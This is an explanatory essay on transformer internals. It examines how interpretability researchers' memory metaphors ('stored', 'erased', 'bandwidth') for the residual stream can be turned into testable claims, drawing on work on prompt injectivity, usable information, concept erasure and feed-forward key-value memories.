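# Storage, deletion and bandwidth metaphors for transformer internals

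## How a transformer passes vectors between layers, and where the memory vocabulary comes from

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model, takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Each of its layers works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes its results to later layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and internal values, often describe this process in words from computer hardware. They say that one part of the network "stores" a fact, another "deletes" what an earlier part wrote, and the channel between them runs short of "bandwidth". Much of this vocabulary comes from a few paragraphs of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a long paper that is mostly about something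 else.

Words like "deleted" and "bandwidth" lead people to conclusions that do not follow from the architecture alone, as its arithmetic shows. Someone who hears that a layer deleted a name will probably assume that later layers cannot recover it, and someone who hears that bandwidth is scarce will expect a wider model to do better.

### The residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of embeddings supplies a starting vector for each token. The length of that vector, d, is the width of the model, and it ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models up to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at a position into one score (a logit) for every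 token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Two kinds of block alternate on the way: attention blocks and feed-forward blocks (also known as MLPs). Both treat the stream in the same way. A block takes a normalised copy of the stream, computes a vector from the copy, and adds that vector to the original:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ))

Here xₗ is the stream before block l and Fₗ is whatever the block computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of extremely large values in the stream, writes the update in this form, with one F for each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, describe the arrangement as standard in modern language models and point out that every output enters with the same fixed weight of one. If one follows the update from the first block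 to the last, the result is a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + output of block 1 + output of block 2 + …

In this vocabulary, writing to the stream means adding a vector to it. A component is anything that reads the stream and writes to it, whether an attention head, a single neuron, or a whole block.

### What normalisation hides

The normalised copy deserves more attention than it usually gets. The original transformer used layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and some other recent models use a simpler method, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed that method on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean does little good and that the rescaling does the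 work. RMS normalisation divides each entry by the root mean square of all of them:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √( (1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ² + ε )

The gᵢ are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore ε, doubling x doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the result stays the same. A block's input therefore depends on the direction of the stream but not on its overall size.

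A stream with only two entries, (3, 4), has a root mean square of about 3.54, and its normalised copy (with all gᵢ equal to one) is about (0.85, 1.13). The stream (6, 8) has exactly the same normalised copy, so any block must give the same output for both. If that output is (−3, 0), adding it reduces the first entry from 3 to 0 in the first stream, but only from 6 to 3 in the second. A block that removes something completely in one context may therefore remove only part of it in another, even with the same weights and the same normalised input. Normalisation removes the stream's scale from the block's input, but training can find ways to preserve it. For example, an entry that holds a constant value shrinks under normalisation when the rest of the stream grows, so its normalised value carries information about the scale.

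The effect of a write also depends on the size of the stream. If a block adds a vector of length 1, at right angles, to a stream of length 10, the stream turns by almost 6 degrees; at length 100 it turns by about half a degree. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) criticises the standard design because normalisation removes the information a layer would need to calibrate its output. Chen and colleagues add that the stream tends to grow with depth, which progressively dilutes each layer's contribution. So a vector can lose influence over the later layers even if no component has subtracted anything from it.

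### Attention heads

Token positions exchange information only in the attention blocks. Each block has several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. A head separately computes how much each position attends to the others and what information moves between them.

The first is choosing positions. From the normalised stream at the current position i, the head computes a query vector qᵢ, and from the stream at each position j up to and including i it computes a key vector kⱼ. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights:

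Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

Implementations also divide the scores by a constant before turning them into weights. The weights are positive and must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even if no earlier position matches its query. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that used certain tokens as a sort of resting position when this happened. The vectors they read from those tokens were small, so the heads added little to the residual stream.

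The second job is moving content. At each position j the head multiplies the stream by a value matrix W_V, which compresses it from d numbers to the head's own width, often 64 or 128. The head averages these value vectors with the weights Aᵢⱼ, and an output matrix W_O expands the average back to d numbers:

head output at i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

The value and output matrices are both linear, so they act together as a single matrix W_O W_V, which determines what the head adds for each vector it attends to. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The queries and keys determine which positions those vectors come from.

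An induction head, which Elhage and colleagues describe, shows the two jobs together. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. At the first "Potter", a head in an earlier layer has already written the equivalent of "the token before this one was Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the key at "Potter", its values carry that token's identity across, and its output raises the logit for "Potter". Here the early head's write changed the later head's keys, and therefore where it attended. In other cases an early write passes through the values and changes what the later head moves. Anyone who claims that one head removes another head's output has to specify which of these routes they mean.

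### Feed-forward neurons

A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, and each neuron has an input vector, an activation and an output vector. The activation is one number:

a = φ(w_in · x̂ + b)

where x̂ is the normalised stream, b is a learned offset and φ is a simple non-linear function, for example one that returns zero for every negative number. The neuron then adds a · w_out to the stream. (Llama-type models use a gated variant, with two input vectors for each neuron and a product of the two results, but the output side is the same.) The block's output is the sum over all its neurons.

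Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an idealised example. A neuron's input vector responds to the combination of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", its activation passes the threshold, and its output vector points along a direction that represents being in San Francisco. One could say that the neuron "stores" the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. They caution that real features rarely correspond to single neurons, and that a block usually spreads such an association over many of them. People use "memory" both for the weights, which contain the association and stay fixed after training, and for the stream, which holds only what the current text has called up.

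### Tools for measuring what a component does

Direct logit attribution scores a component by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, which gives the amount it adds to each token's logit (Elhage and colleagues plot this quantity for heads as the "logit effect"). The method skips all later layers, so it misses any effect the component has by changing their inputs.

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from a run on a different input, or with zero, and measures the change in the output. Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether the value is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

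Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that it usually lies outside the range of values that occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unusual inputs.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the text from the stream vector. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but it doesn't show whether the model's later layers use it.

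The terms "patching" and "ablation" overlap, and usage varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as a type of ablation, but notes that "ablation" usually suggests deleting a value and "patching" suggests editing it. "Delete" is quite exact for these experiments. Later layers receive only the sum of the components' outputs, but the software computes each output separately before adding it, so a researcher can remove one and leave the others as they were.

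### What the 2021 paper said

Elhage and colleagues note that because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there "unless another layer actively deletes it". They therefore describe the stream's dimensions as something like "memory" or "bandwidth". They found that the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for the layers in between. Comparing the number of neurons with the number of dimensions, they also argued that demand for this space should be very high.

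"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests that some neurons and heads may do a kind of "memory management" by reading a vector from the residual stream and writing out its negative, perhaps because demand for the stream's bandwidth is high. The suggestion is based on two observations. Some neurons have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in the matrix W_O W_V.

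An eigenvector v of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. If a head puts all its weight on its own position and reads v there, it adds λv, and the stream then holds (1 + λ)v. If λ = −1, nothing of v remains. If λ = −0.5, half of it remains, and if λ = −2, the stream holds −v, which is the same size as v but points in the opposite direction. Cancellation means adding a vector that points against one already in the stream, so that their sum shrinks along that direction. Normalisation divides what the head reads by the size of the stream, so a negative eigenvalue shows that the head adds a vector opposing v, but not how much of v is left.

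The paper is tentative about all of this, referring to "hints" and saying that such weights "may indicate" deletion. The passage gives no count of these neurons and heads and reports no experiment on them. The small models the paper analyzes have at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, so the remark about neurons must rest on other models. A note on contributions credits Elhage with the evidence for the remark.

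The paper also allows that these mechanisms may delete information conditionally, "operating only in some cases", which would change what the finding means. Suppose an early layer writes the financial sense of "bank", and a later head subtracts it because the sentence also contains "mud" and "fish". That subtraction corrects a wrong guess and would be useful even in a model with unlimited space, so finding it is no evidence about whether space is short. Only deletion that happens because other components need the space would support describing it as memory management, and a negative eigenvalue could result from either kind of deletion.

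It seems better to say that transformer blocks only ever add vectors to the stream, and that adding a vector can make information already there harder or impossible to recover. Beckmann and Queloz, who draw on the 2021 paper, hold that a block only adds to the information in the stream, "without erasing or distorting information from earlier layers". This is right about the operation, since each term remains part of the sum. But the next layer receives only the total, which is 0 whether the sum was 5 + (−5) or 3 + (−3). Their own account of negation requires something similar. They say that when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, a feed-forward block might lower the activation of a "Los Angeles" feature. If an earlier layer had written that feature, this is cancellation.

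### Addresses, overwriting and rates in an ordinary computer

In a computer, the borrowed words have fairly fixed meanings. Storing a value means putting it at an address, a number that identifies one location, and reading that address later returns only that value. Overwriting replaces the old value with a new one, and the processor does not need to read the old value first. Deleting a file is looser, because the operating system often just removes the file from its index and leaves the data on the disk until something else takes the space. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can move per second.

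The residual stream has no addresses in this sense. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The architecture therefore gives the seventeenth coordinate no special standing as a location, although training may still favour particular coordinates. What remains is directions. One component can write along a direction u, and a later one can take the dot product of the stream with u, but the result is a total:

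u · x = u · (embedding) + u · (output of block 1) + u · (output of block 2) + …

Two writes along the same direction add up to a single number, and writes along directions that are not at right angles affect each other's readings. Some other architectures come closer to addressed memory. In DeltaNet-type linear attention, the layer keeps a matrix as its memory, and a key vector determines where in the matrix a correction goes. Even there, as *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) points out, the layer can correct only what is stored under the key it is currently writing to, so stale content under another key stays until a later write reaches it.

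Exact overwriting is missing too. "Addition can only accumulate", write Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*: to replace an earlier value, a block has to infer what the value currently is and emit the difference. Their alternative builds the comparison into the update:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + β (v − k · xₗ) k

Here k is a unit vector along the block's output, v is a target number and β is a gate between 0 and 2. When β = 1, the stream's component along k is replaced by v, and everything perpendicular to k stays the same. The term k · xₗ is computed from the raw stream, so the update can use the scale that normalisation removes from an ordinary block's input.

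Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 49 billion tokens. At 124 million parameters, the prediction error (validation loss) was 2.8543 for the ordinary transformer and 2.8482 with the new update; at 354 million, it was 2.6053 and 2.6039. When they removed only the subtraction from the smaller model and kept the added parameters, the loss rose to 2.8608, so those parameters do not explain the gain. But the gains are small and each figure comes from a single training run, so the larger model's gain could easily be noise. An ordinary transformer seems to lose rather little by having no exact overwrite. These results are compatible with two explanations: its blocks may learn to compute the differences themselves, or they may seldom need to replace anything.

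Bandwidth is a more awkward metaphor. At every position, each layer passes d numbers to the next, which can be described as a rate of d numbers per layer, with depth in place of time. But the 2021 paper also uses d for "memory", and in a computer the two quantities are separate, because a value sitting in memory uses none of the connection's capacity to move data. In a transformer, a vector that layer 3 writes and layer 40 reads has to travel through every layer in between and occupies its direction in the stream the whole way, so storage and transmission use the same d numbers. The value of d alone also doesn't determine an amount of information, since what a later layer can recover depends on the precision of the numbers and on how much other writes overlap with the one it reads.

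## Turning "stored", "erased" and "out of room" into claims that can be tested

Suppose a researcher reports that layer 20 erases the name of a person in the text. This could mean that a vector has disappeared from the residual stream, that nobody could recover the name from what remains, or that later layers have stopped acting on it. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so an experiment that supports one may not be evidence for or against the others.

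Under the vector reading, a metaphor is a claim about how much of a given vector is in the stream. Under the information reading, it is a claim about what someone could recover from the stream, and under the use reading, it is a claim about what later components do with the content.

| Word | Vector reading | Information reading | Use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stored" | The stream contains a sizeable amount of the vector v. | A reader of a stated kind can work out the content from the stream. | Later components act on the content. |
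| "Erased" | A component adds enough of −v that little of v remains. | A reader that could work out the content before can no longer do so. | Later components stop acting on the content. |
| "Out of room" | The vectors that components write overlap heavily. | No reader of a stated kind can recover everything that the layers wrote. | Later components make errors that a wider stream would prevent. |

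Researchers test the vector reading with dot products. They pick a vector and measure how much of it the stream contains before and after a component writes, for example with the projection ratio. The measurement is exact, but it concerns only the chosen vector. The same content may also lie along another direction, and later components may not read along this one. Layers add their outputs to the stream, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns that this does not make the stream linear in a way that helps researchers much. For example, halving a vector need not halve its effect on the prediction.

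To test the information reading, researchers train a probe or try to reconstruct the text. Success shows that a method of that type can recover the content, provided the probe didn't just memorise its training labels. A common control is to train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. Failure is harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that people often take low accuracy as a sign that the property is absent, though the probe may have been too weak.

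Testing the use reading requires an intervention such as activation patching or ablation, because inspecting the residual stream alone doesn't show what later layers will do with it. The results of an intervention can still be misleading, since it may change more than the content in question, and later layers may compensate for the loss.

### An example with three directions

Let a, b and c be orthogonal unit vectors. Let s be a feature of the text that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, say +1 for a question and −1 for a statement.

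In the first case, an early component always adds 5a and a later one always adds −5a. On the vector reading, the erasure is complete, but no information is lost because 5a was the same for every text. Removing 5a may still affect later layers. If the rest of the stream is 2s along b, scaling the stream to unit length gives the part along b a size of 2/√29, or about 0.37, while 5a is present. Once 5a is gone, that size is 1, nearly three times as large.

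In the second case, the stream holds 2s along a and 0.1s along b, and a component cancels the a part. The projection on a is now zero, but the sign of the b part still gives s, so anyone who measured only the projection on a would wrongly report that the model had erased s. The accuracy of the b copy depends on what else the stream contains. If other writes add random noise along b with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign is right 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it is right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. With that same noise, the sign of the original copy along a would have been right 98% of the time.

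In the third case, nothing subtracts from the 2s along a, but a component adds 40c. After scaling to unit length, the a part falls from 1 to 2/√1604, or about 0.05, so a reader with fixed weights sees a signal 20 times weaker. A neuron that fires when the a part of its input exceeds 0.5 would have responded to s before and will never respond to it now. Still, the vector is intact, and a probe with larger weights would recover s perfectly. (Streams in trained models do grow with depth, so the case is not far-fetched.)

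### Does a transformer lose anything about its prompt?

On the information reading, the strongest claim of erasure is that two different texts leave the model in exactly the same state, so nobody could tell from the stream which one went in. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for practically every setting of the weights, the map from a prompt to the final stream vector at its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different vectors.

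The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual kind for language models. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite, and each block needs at least one attention head. Every operation must be real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Softmax, layer normalisation with a positive ε and smooth activation functions such as GELU qualify. ReLU, which returns zero for every negative number, does not qualify because it has a kink at zero. The weights must start as random draws from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

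The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make the final state just that token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ earlier, they use an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and carries the difference to the last position. A random draw of the weights therefore has zero probability of giving these two prompts the same final state. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that this happens for any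 pair is also zero.

Training does not undo this, because a gradient step cannot collapse a whole region of weights onto the collision set. The step is itself a real-analytic map, and outside a set of zero volume it only stretches and bends the space of weights locally. The argument also covers training on random batches.

All this is consistent with the fact that normalisation gives the streams (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same normalised copy. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary vectors, but are invertible in a restricted sense, on the inputs they can actually receive. Prompts give a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there is no reason to expect any two of them to coincide exactly.

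The conference version by Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) also reports a search for collisions. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed corpus and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. No pair came within 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. By their count this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collision.

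Such tests sample a tiny part of an enormous set, so the claim depends mostly on the proof. The growing distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports similar measurements on Llama and Qwen models and attributes the growth to the increasing length of the residual stream vectors. After rescaling for length, the gaps stayed roughly the same from layer to layer.

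The inversion method, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt from its stream vectors one token at a time. The vector at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. Once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT can run the model with each candidate for the next token until the computed vector matches the observed one. Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size trials, and in practice using gradients to choose candidates finds the right one much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small. This took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when they tried candidates in random order. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 different prompts and also recovered all of them.

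SIPIT needs the stream vectors at every position, though, and recovers only one new token from each. The theorem is about the last vector alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave inverting it efficiently to future work. Later papers sometimes miss this difference. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) overstates what SIPIT does by describing it as reconstructing the prompt from a single last-token state.

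In exact arithmetic, no block of a typical transformer literally erases any information about the prompt, however much it subtracts. Even deleting a whole direction from the residual stream makes two states identical only if they differed only along that direction. Because this result is so general, defining "stored" by information content is nearly useless for distinguishing components unless we specify what reads the information. Without that restriction, the last-token state "stores" the whole prompt and everything that follows from it, including the answer the model is going to give, even at layers where the model has not yet computed it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to output probabilities, under which the final next-token probabilities would also identify the prompt.

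### Finite precision

Actual models compute with finite-precision numbers, not real numbers. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state, though nearly all of these would be gibberish. The proof also doesn't quite describe how people train large models. Von Strauss extends it to each layer separately and to optimisers such as Adam, but sets aside gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common.

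Two different prompts can also be indistinguishable in practice without having identical final states. Before the injectivity result appeared, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that the final states of a text and the same text with its last token repeated once more can become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, because the extra token makes less and less difference to the attention averages. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the states for two runs of the digit 1 differed by little more than the rounding error at around 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

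These results are consistent, since a distance can be positive and still too small to matter. How small it is depends on the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the minimum distance in GPT-2 levels off as prompts get longer, but they sampled ordinary text and code, where long runs of a single digit are rare.

In their own check on low precision, they rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, but the stream vectors can still take finely spaced values, so this result doesn't show whether coarser states would collide. von Strauss rounded the activations instead, which forces the states onto a coarse grid. He saw no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The separation between the hardest pairs also shrank with longer contexts. On this evidence, exact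 collisions seem rare at the precision people normally use, at least for ordinary prompts, but near-collisions are a problem for some repetitive ones.

### What a particular reader can recover

The other objection to the injectivity result would hold even with perfect precision. SIPIT recovers text by running the model repeatedly, while the next layer processes the stream only once, with fixed weights. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. If the injectivity result is right, the token's identity was available throughout, so the changes in accuracy reflect how easily a linear probe could read it.

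Słowikowski and Majewski measured how much prompt recovery depends on the computation spent on inversion. Besides testing SIPIT, they built their own inversion method and varied the number of optimisation steps it could take per token. It recovered about 14% of prompts exactly with 250 steps and 84% with 2,000. When they also let it check more candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%, although the states were equally informative in every case.

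Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this dependence on the reader into a definition. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's information theory it is as informative about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with limited means it is close to worthless. They therefore fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define how uncertain the reader remains about Y after seeing X:

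H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V achieves

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the true value y when it sees x. Usable information is the amount by which X lowers this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it is the R² of the regression multiplied by the variance of Y.

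The third case of the example shows the difference. Let V be the set of all predictors that give s = +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w · x̂ − k)), where x̂ is the stream scaled to unit length, k is any constant and the weight vector w has length at most 4. The best predictor in V gets 0.97 of the one bit in s before the model adds 40c, and 0.14 bits afterwards. Without the limit on w, predictors could get arbitrarily close to the full bit both before and after. The claim that adding 40c destroyed most of the information about s is therefore true for predictors with this limit and false for predictors without it.

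Usable information can also increase as layers process the stream, even though the data processing inequality rules out any increase in Shannon information about the world. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information but makes the contents available to people who couldn't break the code. Xu and colleagues regard the features that neural networks learn in the same way. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. A layer could therefore make content inaccessible to later layers without removing any of it, which may be the closest thing to erasure that the injectivity theorem allows.

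### Removing a concept and watching the predictions

To test whether the model itself uses a concept, one can edit the residual stream so that the concept can no longer be decoded from it, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predictions change.

Linear concept erasure changes the stream vectors so that no linear predictor can do better than guessing the most common answer. For a feature with two values, it is enough to make the average stream vector the same for both. The best weights for a logistic regression (a linear predictor that outputs probabilities) are then all zero. In the second case of the example, the two averages differ by 4a + 0.2b. Cancelling the a part leaves a difference of 0.2b, so a linear predictor can still predict the feature. Removing the single direction 2a + 0.1b removes both copies.

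A nonlinear function may still be able to recover a property that has been linearly erased. Suppose the stream is t along a plus u along b, where t and u are independent and each is +1 or −1, and s is their product. The average stream vector is zero for both values of s, so logistic regression learns nothing about s. But |t + u| is 2 when s = +1 and 0 when s = −1, and a feed-forward block can compute it with two neurons. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the normalised stream, so linear erasure is a reasonable model of what an attention head can no longer pick up through any one of them, but it is a poor model for feed-forward blocks.

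Amnesic probing uses this kind of erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. A researcher trains a linear probe for the property, such as whether a word is a noun, and projects out the direction the probe uses. She repeats this until no linear probe succeeds, then runs the later layers on the altered vectors and measures how much the predictions get worse. As a control, she removes the same number of random directions. If the predictions get worse only when the probe directions are removed, the later layers probably relied on the property or on something that shared its directions. If neither removal makes them worse, the later layers may not use the property, or they may recover it from a nonlinear form or from another token position.

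Different interventions can lead to different conclusions about what a model uses. Bell looked for the 128 directions in the middle of a model along which small changes to the stream most affect the prediction error. In Mistral-7B, they accounted for more than 99% of the measured sensitivity. Yet removing them barely changed the model's next-token probabilities (a divergence of 0.06 nats), while keeping only them changed the probabilities by several nats, enough to ruin the predictions. In GPT-2 models, removing the most sensitive directions had the larger effect. Bell's estimates for the larger models rest on only 200 examples, and the directions were not stable when he split the sample, so the 99% is probably too high. Still, changing a direction slightly can affect the prediction a good deal even when removing it has little effect, so a claim about use should say which of these the researcher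 did.

The differences between prompts are spread across many more directions. Bell found that, across ten models, the 128 sensitive directions contained about as much of the distance between prompts as 128 random directions would. Most of what identifies a prompt in the stream therefore seems to lie outside the directions where small changes affect the prediction most.

### When a state represents something

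Philosophers have a related worry about the word "represents". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the objection that correlations are common: a probe's success at detecting cats from an activity pattern does not guarantee that the pattern represents cats. The injectivity result makes correlations about as common as they could be, since the last-token state correlates perfectly with every property of the prompt.

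Harding's *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for representing a property. The activations must contain information about the property, the system must use that information for some task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria match the information reading and the use reading quite closely. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task at a time makes the results less general, and it considers the third criterion unnecessary. For claims about erasure, tying representation to a task looks more like an advantage, because a model may stop using a name to choose a pronoun but still use it to answer a question.

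Beckmann and Queloz also require the state to be selective. Their example is a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction that responds whenever the bridge comes up could equally be a direction for bridges or for famous landmarks, so researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model, also checked that its strongest responses occurred only for this bridge. When they then forced the direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model exploits the direction. The result shows that the direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about what later layers do with the direction at ordinary values, which is what the use reading concerns.

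*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a serious theory has to explain how a state comes to have one determinate content when it correlates with many things. Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, it looks for the answer in the state's downstream consumers, the parts of the system that use the state to guide later processing. In a transformer these are the later heads and neurons, so on this view we can't settle what a vector represents without studying the components that read it.

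### What to settle before running a test

The claim that layer 20 erases a name needs four decisions before anyone can test it.

1. Name the content. It could be the exact token, the identity of the person, or just the fact that the text mentioned someone.
2. Name the place, which means a token position and a point in the network, for example the stream at the name's last token just after block 20.
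3. Name the reader. Later attention heads, a linear probe and an unlimited search can all give different answers.
4. Choose the reading, and say which result would count against the claim.

On the use reading, a first test would swap in the stream vector from a run with a different name. The result fits the claim if the swap changes the model's answer when made just before block 20 but has no effect when made just after. But the result would be the same if block 20 erased nothing and contained the last heads that read the name. A second test can separate these explanations by removing what block 20 writes at that position and repeating the swap after the block. If block 20 was erasing the name, the swap should now change the answer.

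## Testing whether a component stores content

Researchers who say that a transformer stores something may mean facts held in its weights, content carried by the residual stream during one run, or the keys and values kept for earlier tokens. A test for a fact in the weights has to cover many prompts, whereas activation patching can test what depends on a residual stream vector in a single run. The keys and values last as long as the text is in use, and software can remove them one token at a time.

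### The key-value cache

The saved keys and values come closest to storage in an ordinary computer. As a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because no position reads from a later one. Software therefore computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache. In a model with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of width 128 per layer, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Later tokens can read only these numbers from that token's position.

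Unlike a read from a computer's memory, a head's lookup in the cache returns a weighted average of all the values. Evicting a token from the cache also affects the remaining tokens, because the softmax spreads its share of attention over them. This can do serious damage if the token was an attention sink. The evicted token's content may also survive elsewhere. In the "Mrs Potter" example, an early head has already added "the token before this one was Mrs" to the stream at "Potter", so the later layers' cache entries for "Potter" still hold a trace of "Mrs" after it is evicted.

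Still, the cache has separate entries in known places, and removing one doesn't change the numbers in the others. That makes it a useful standard for judging the claim that a network stores facts in its weights.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

This claim mostly concerns feed-forward layers. Call the input vector of neuron i its key, kᵢ, and its output vector its value, vᵢ. If we leave out the offsets, a layer with the non-linear function φ turns the normalised stream x̂ into

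FF(x̂) = φ(k₁ · x̂) v₁ + φ(k₂ · x̂) v₂ + φ(k₃ · x̂) v₃ + …

A feed-forward layer outputs a sum of vectors, each weighted by how well the input matches a neuron's key. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is nearly identical to an older design, the neural memory, which uses a softmax to turn the matches into weights. In a feed-forward layer the weights need not sum to one, so the layer can return very little when no key matches. Its keys and values are fixed after training, whereas those in the key-value cache come from the current text.

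Geva and colleagues then tested what the keys respond to. They picked ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In the lower layers the examples often shared a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

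To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix and took the token with the highest score. They compared it with the next token in the example that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreed up to 3.5% of the time in higher layers. A uniformly random guess would be right 0.0004% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because always guessing "the" would be right several per cent of the time. A fairer control would pair each output vector with another neuron's examples.

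The top 25 examples for a neuron are also extreme cases. On ordinary text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token for the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token for any single neuron. When the layer's token did match a neuron's, it was usually a common word like "of". So this memory normally returns a blend of hundreds of values.

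### What happens when keys overlap

Blending matters because keys are rarely at right angles. Take two unit keys, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6, and two unit values v₁ and v₂ at right angles to each other. A single matrix can hold both associations:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

The term v₁k₁ᵀ multiplies v₁ by the dot product of the input with k₁. Asking with the first key gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + 0.6 v₂

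The matrix's output includes 0.6 of the second value, so the matrix does not store the two associations in separate slots. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) relies on nearly orthogonal embeddings to get a clean output from this kind of matrix.

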